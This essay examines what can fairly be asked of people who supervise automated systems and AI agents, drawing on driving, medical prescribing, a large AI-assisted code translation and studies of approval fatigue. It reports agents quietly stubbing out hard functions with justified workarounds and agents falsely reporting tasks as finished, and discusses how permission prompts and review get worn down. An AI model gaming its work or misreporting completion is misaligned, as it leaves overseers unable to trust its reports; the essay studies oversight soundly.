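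The last remedy is a backup that needs no human. If a driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car can slow down, turn on its hazard lights and stop. This is much better than letting it drive on, though a car stopped in a motorway lane is itself an obstacle. Some of the best evidence for an automatic backup comes from Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, in which emergency braking usually avoided the collision with nobody watching the road. But automatic braking needs a sensor that detects the danger, and it sometimes brakes when there is none. It works best when it doesn't depend on the system it is supposed to correct, because if both use the same faulty sensor, they will probably fail together.

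### A doctor for the first hundred patients

A supervisor's job can also get smaller over time, as the machine builds up a record. Suppose a health service lets an AI prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and a physician's review loosens in three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, the physician approves every prescription.
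- Up to the 500th patient, the physician reviews the AI's decisions after it has made them.
- After that, the physician checks a weekly sample.

In the first stage, the physician can clearly do the task. Doctors know how to treat acne, the list is short, and nobody is harmed if the physician takes an extra ten minutes. In the second stage, the physician can no longer stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it, but can still phone the patient. A skin cream is unlikely to do serious harm in a day or two.

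How much do the early stages show? Suppose the physician finds no serious errors in n patients. The highest error rate p that is still reasonably consistent with this, at the usual 95% level, is given by

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 100 patients, p is about 3%, and for 500 it is about 0.6%. So a perfect record with the first 100 patients wouldn't rule out a serious error in every 35 or 40 patients. These figures assume that the physician would have noticed any errors. If automation bias led the physician to approve everything, a perfect record would show very little, so it would be worth planting a few bad prescriptions in the first stage. It would also make sense to loosen the review only if the AI had done well, not just because it had reached a certain number of patients.

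In the third stage, the physician looks for patterns of error and corrects the system. Gaube and colleagues call this "systemic" oversight, as distinct from "real-time" oversight, in which a person tries to stop each mistake before it does harm. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, 1% of them are wrong, and the physician checks 20. Each week's sample has only an 18% chance of containing an error, but over ten weeks the chance of finding at least one is 87%. By then the AI has made about 20 errors and the physician has probably seen about two. That may be enough to raise the alarm, but it would be unreasonable to blame the physician for the other 18.

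Few supervisors have such an easy case. In a similar scheme for cars, someone would watch the first 100 journeys closely and then check recordings from a sample. This might reveal that the cars tend to overlook stopped vans, but it couldn't undo a collision that had already happened, whereas someone using the cream can still be phoned and told to stop.

### What the remedies cost

All of these measures cost money, and some reduce the supervisor's privacy. A camera that tracks her eyes for eight hours a day also records her yawning, crying or talking to her children. It will also sometimes misjudge whether she is paying attention. Suppose she is inattentive at 1% of moments, and the camera detects 95% of these but also raises a false alarm at 2% of the moments when she is paying attention. Out of 10,000 moments, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 198, so about two thirds of its alarms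 are false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only plays a chime, but it would be very unfair if her employer counted the alarms and docked her pay.

Monitoring supervisors more closely can also make them worse at their jobs. Sterz and colleagues note that people who feel accountable for their decisions may pay more attention, but may also feel more stressed. If they have to write a report each time they override the machine, they may let a doubtful decision pass. When the job is dull, some people override the machine's output just to feel needed. Participants at a seminar described by Langer and colleagues invented a border guard called Otto, who resorts to workarounds and burns out because AI has reduced his work to a formality. Filming Otto would show his employer when he stops paying attention, but wouldn't give him a reason to start again.

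One compromise is to use most of the recordings only to help the supervisor, by telling her when to rest or which errors she tends to miss, and to delete them after a few weeks. After a serious accident, investigators would still need to see what she was doing, along with the company's records of how often its supervisors' attention failed and how it responded. A company that collects such data can't easily claim it believed its supervisors could do the job. Tesla, for example, had recorded all 23 of McGee's strikeouts before his crash in Key Largo.

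## What can fairly be asked of people who supervise AI agents?

The woman on the motorway has one road to watch and would recognise a stopped van as soon as she noticed it. A person supervising an AI agent may have to watch it take hundreds of small steps in an hour, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages, often faster than anyone can read a record of them. Nearly all the steps are harmless, and a harmful one can look much like the rest.

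Supervising an agent is easier than her job in one way, because the supervisor can usually pause the agent and take as long as necessary to think. But an unpaused agent can delete a database while its supervisor is still reading about what it did ten minutes ago.

Even perfect vigilance may not be enough, because a pattern of actions can be harmful when no single action is. Baum and colleagues imagine a "Secretary Agent" that manages the email of a professor who leads a research group. It drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Over a week it declines many meetings, each for a good reason, such as a scheduling conflict. But students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already booked the time, so the agent mostly turns away students. The professor cares a great deal about supervising her students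 and would be unhappy to learn this. Yet if the agent had asked her about each refusal, she might well have approved them all.

### A hundred lines a minute

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes an extreme case of speed. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and Jarred Sumner, its creator, wanted to translate it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. He works at Anthropic, and he had about 64 copies of the company's AI, Claude, working at once. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days. If we take the original's size as a guide and assume that he worked eight hours a day, he was supervising

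535,496 ÷ (11 × 8 × 60) ≈ 101 lines a minute

This figure is probably too low, because the change he finally accepted added just over a million lines, or about 191 a minute. At their peak the agents wrote about 1,300 a minute. If Sumner could read and judge one line every two seconds without a break, he would need 37 eight-hour days to get through a text as long as the original.

So Sumner couldn't have read it all in 11 days, and he doesn't say he did. But "I had no time" would be a poor excuse if something went wrong, because he could have spent two months reading, whereas the driver can't get an extra second before the crash. To defend himself, Sumner would have to show that what he did instead was good enough.

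Sumner relied mostly on tests. Bun already had a large set of them, which worked whatever language Bun was written in. On one operating system they made almost 1.4 million checks. The new code had to pass every test before Sumner accepted it, and he confirmed that the tests were really running. He had also spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, and tried them on three files before having the agents translate all 1,448. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code on the assumption that it was wrong.

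Sumner read a lot of the code himself alongside the original, though not every line, and watched for signs of trouble. This was enough for him to notice that, at one stage, the agents were replacing difficult functions with placeholders and writing long comments to justify their workarounds. He changed the reviewers' instructions so that they rejected any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

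Sumner lists 19 known errors that the translation introduced and the tests missed, all of which his team has since fixed. One came from a line that looked almost identical in both languages but did nothing in the released version of the new program. A careful reader might have missed that too. Another came from a temporary value that the agents had left in the code, which cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Anyone who read that line would probably have noticed the problem, because a comment marked the value as temporary.

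It is therefore fair to ask Sumner why he trusted the tests and whether he searched for leftover placeholders before accepting the code. Nobody could have expected him to read every line at that speed, so it would be unfair to ask why he approved a particular one as if he had read it.

His case is also unusually favourable, because he had a working original to compare the new code with and the agents hadn't written the tests they had to pass. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although an agent may write both the code and the tests. The professor with the Secretary Agent has no tests.

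### Why people click "approve"

Many agents ask for permission before they do anything that might cause damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. Asking for permission may therefore give users less control than it seems to.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Most of the permission requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. They may reject plans more often because they read them more carefully, or because plans contain more to disagree with.

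Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Fatigue made them much worse, but about five in six missed the danger even when they were fresh, so rest would restore them only to a poor starting point, as with the vigilance decrement.

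The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise how badly people do, because it published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. But even if people refused three times as many dangerous commands when their own files were at risk, they would still approve more than half of them.

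Unlike the driver, the people who approved the dangerous command had it in front of them and could take their time. Reading 100 requests at 15 seconds each takes only 25 minutes. Nearly all of these people could have refused, on Vranas's broad definition of "can". But the requests interrupt other work, look alike, and are almost all harmless. When 86 people in 100 approve a dangerous command, we can infer very little from one person's approval about how careful she is. It would be fairer to blame her if the agent rarely asked for permission and she approved the deletion of a database without reading the request.

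Supervision gets harder with more agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for cases in which agents act faster than people can review their actions, and points out that this can begin long before anything goes wrong. A clean record may therefore mean only that the agents haven't yet made a serious mistake.

### How supervising wears people down

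Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to get her own work done while also judging the agent's requests, keeping track of a long plan and imagining what might go wrong. The more the agent does, the less practice she gets at the work she is supposed to check. This is the irony Bainbridge described. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' developers met it on a small scale when a tiny change to an agent's code, such as a different font size, required a long time working out how the code worked.

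Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for a lasting loss of skill is mostly indirect. They cite an observational study of doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have less connectivity between parts of the brain. Neither study is about supervising agents, and lower brain connectivity while people write with a model doesn't show that they have lost the ability to write without one. For approval fatigue, they cite Anthropic, a study of bored people supervising several unmanned vehicles, and an anonymously written online encyclopedia. They make a strong case that people supervise agents badly, but a weaker one that people get worse at it over months or years.

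Mitchell and colleagues also worry about companies using people's approvals to train their agents. A tired user may approve a confident, simple summary without checking it. If the developer counts this as success, the next version may produce more such summaries, which would be even easier to approve without thinking. They present this as a possibility, not something they have observed.

The proposals give developers and employers different tasks. Developers should have the agent ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgment, and let it finish a sensible unit of work so that the user can review the changes together. They could also have the user write down her own view before she sees the agent's. Employers should use familiar remedies such as breaks and planted errors, and have people regularly do the work without AI.

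Mitchell and colleagues would also want the person who approves the agent's work to gain nothing from approving it. A company can arrange this, but someone using an agent for her own work can't, because she both supervises the agent and wants the job finished. There is also some evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them think harder, so a developer who builds one may lose customers.

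One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only offers results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Sumner did adapt, but by having tests and reviewers check his agents' work rather than by learning to read faster.

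### Explaining a decision you didn't make

An employee may have to answer for an AI system that she didn't choose and can't overrule. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors made the final decisions themselves, but the bank staff had to tell customers about loan decisions that software had made. Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record".

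One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and all he could say was "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." Two branch managers had seen the system miss important facts, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster, but it gave them few ways to record an exception.

It is fair to ask a loan officer whether he entered the customer's details correctly and passed on any complaint. But he can't give the bank's reasons for refusing the loan if the bank hasn't given them to him. The bank should either supply reasons that he can pass on or give the customer someone else to ask. The interviews can't show how common such jobs are, and much of the software was simpler than today's agents. But more capable software won't help the officer if he still can't see its reasons or change its decision.

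Patterns were hard to check here too. A worker at a chain whose software assigned people to stations wondered why one colleague was "always, always at the bar". He suspected that the system favoured faster workers but had no way to check, and an explanation of his own assignment on one day wouldn't have told him whether it did.

Some advice to companies could put more people in this position. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that an article from MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group recommends naming an accountable human for every decision. If an agent handles dozens of items an hour, the named person will have made hardly any of the decisions herself. The MIT Sloan and BCG article also recommends holding developers and companies responsible, but naming one employee is much easier.

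### Setting the terms in advance

Baum and colleagues think that supervisors of agents should do much of their work before the agent starts. If the professor approves every email, she might as well have no agent. If she only reviews the results later, some harm will already have happened. They therefore propose "anticipatory oversight", in which she writes an agenda for the agent, lets it work, inspects what it did and revises the agenda. The agenda has four parts, which might look like this for the Secretary Agent:

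| Part | What it settles | What the professor might write |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should achieve | Answer routine email and protect my time for research |
| Limits | What it may and may not do | Never send anyone an unpublished manuscript |
| Considerations | What matters when the rules don't settle a case | Students come before journalists, even at short notice |
| Conditions for escalation | When it must stop and ask | Ask me before refusing the same student twice |

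A human secretary would need fewer written instructions. She would learn from working in the department that students matter, and the professor could ask her whether she understood why. Baum and colleagues think that users have to write such things down for an agent because they can't rely on it to pick them up.

The professor won't think of everything at the start. She may not realise how strongly she feels about her students until she sees that the agent has been turning them away, which is why inspection matters. If the agent handles 1,200 items a week (30 an hour for 40 hours), reading each one for 20 seconds would take her 6 hours and 40 minutes. A short summary could reveal the problem much faster, by showing that the agent had refused 30 of 40 requests from students and only 10 of 40 from journalists. But the summary has to group the requests in a useful way. If it reported only that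 the agent had refused half of all requests, she wouldn't see that it was refusing students more often.

Inspection works best when the supervisor can repair the harm. She can apologise to the students and offer them new times, but she can't do much about a confidential manuscript that the agent has already forwarded to half a dozen people, even if each had a plausible reason to ask for it. It therefore makes sense to use firm limits for harm she can't undo and rely on inspection for the rest.

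### Has the duty only moved earlier?

The professor can write an agenda when she has time, without having to stay alert for hours. But she has to foresee how an agent might go wrong, which may be just as hard as noticing a mistake as it happens.

Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews give some reason for doubt. The developers they interviewed rarely watched agents in real time, and all agreed that agents need limits. Some put a lot of effort into setting limits, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. Others kept the default settings, and one couldn't configure the agent because another team had set it up. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did. They also found it hard to know how much detail to give, since things that seemed obvious to them weren't obvious to the agent. These were experienced programmers, most of them at Microsoft, interviewed in the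 summer of 2025. Today's agents probably need less explanation, but most users know far less about software than these developers did.

Anthropic's figures are also discouraging. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. These people did decide in advance what the agent could do without asking, but mainly to stop the interruptions.

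Baum and colleagues accept much of this. They say a system that demands so much of an "unsupported human principal will fail in practice", even if its technical design is sound. Users need tools that make inspection easier, and employers have to give them time for it. Developers could supply a sensible agenda to start from, and a user could test a draft on simulated cases. Baum and colleagues also admit that a company might keep a well-documented agenda and a record of weekly inspections while nobody really checked anything.

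With that support, the earlier duty seems a real improvement. Baum and colleagues ask the professor only to set an agenda and keep revising it, not to foresee every failure, which would be impossible. If the agent turns students away in its first week for a reason she couldn't have anticipated, she owes them an explanation but probably deserves no blame. But if the weekly summary shows the pattern and she changes nothing for two months, the later refusals are her fault.

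Baum and colleagues say that companies should wait to deploy high-risk agents that people can't oversee even with good tools. A user must be able to express her reasons in the agenda, compare the agent's actions with those reasons, and make changes that take effect quickly. They doubt that current systems meet these conditions. In one study they cite, agents reported that they had finished tasks when they hadn't, so a supervisor who read only the reports would not have known that the tasks were unfinished.

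If an agent would do more good than harm, waiting to use it delays that benefit. People can oversee an agent without reading everything it does. Sumner couldn't read all his agents' code, but he still had good evidence about whether it worked. The case for waiting is strongest when an agent can do serious harm and nobody can reliably check its work, whether by reading, testing or looking for patterns.

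A duty to wait also satisfies "ought implies can" much more easily than a duty to watch, because a company can nearly always choose not to deploy a system. The professor can likewise switch off her Secretary Agent. An employee whose manager has told her to run an agent usually can't switch it off, so the duty to wait is her employer's.
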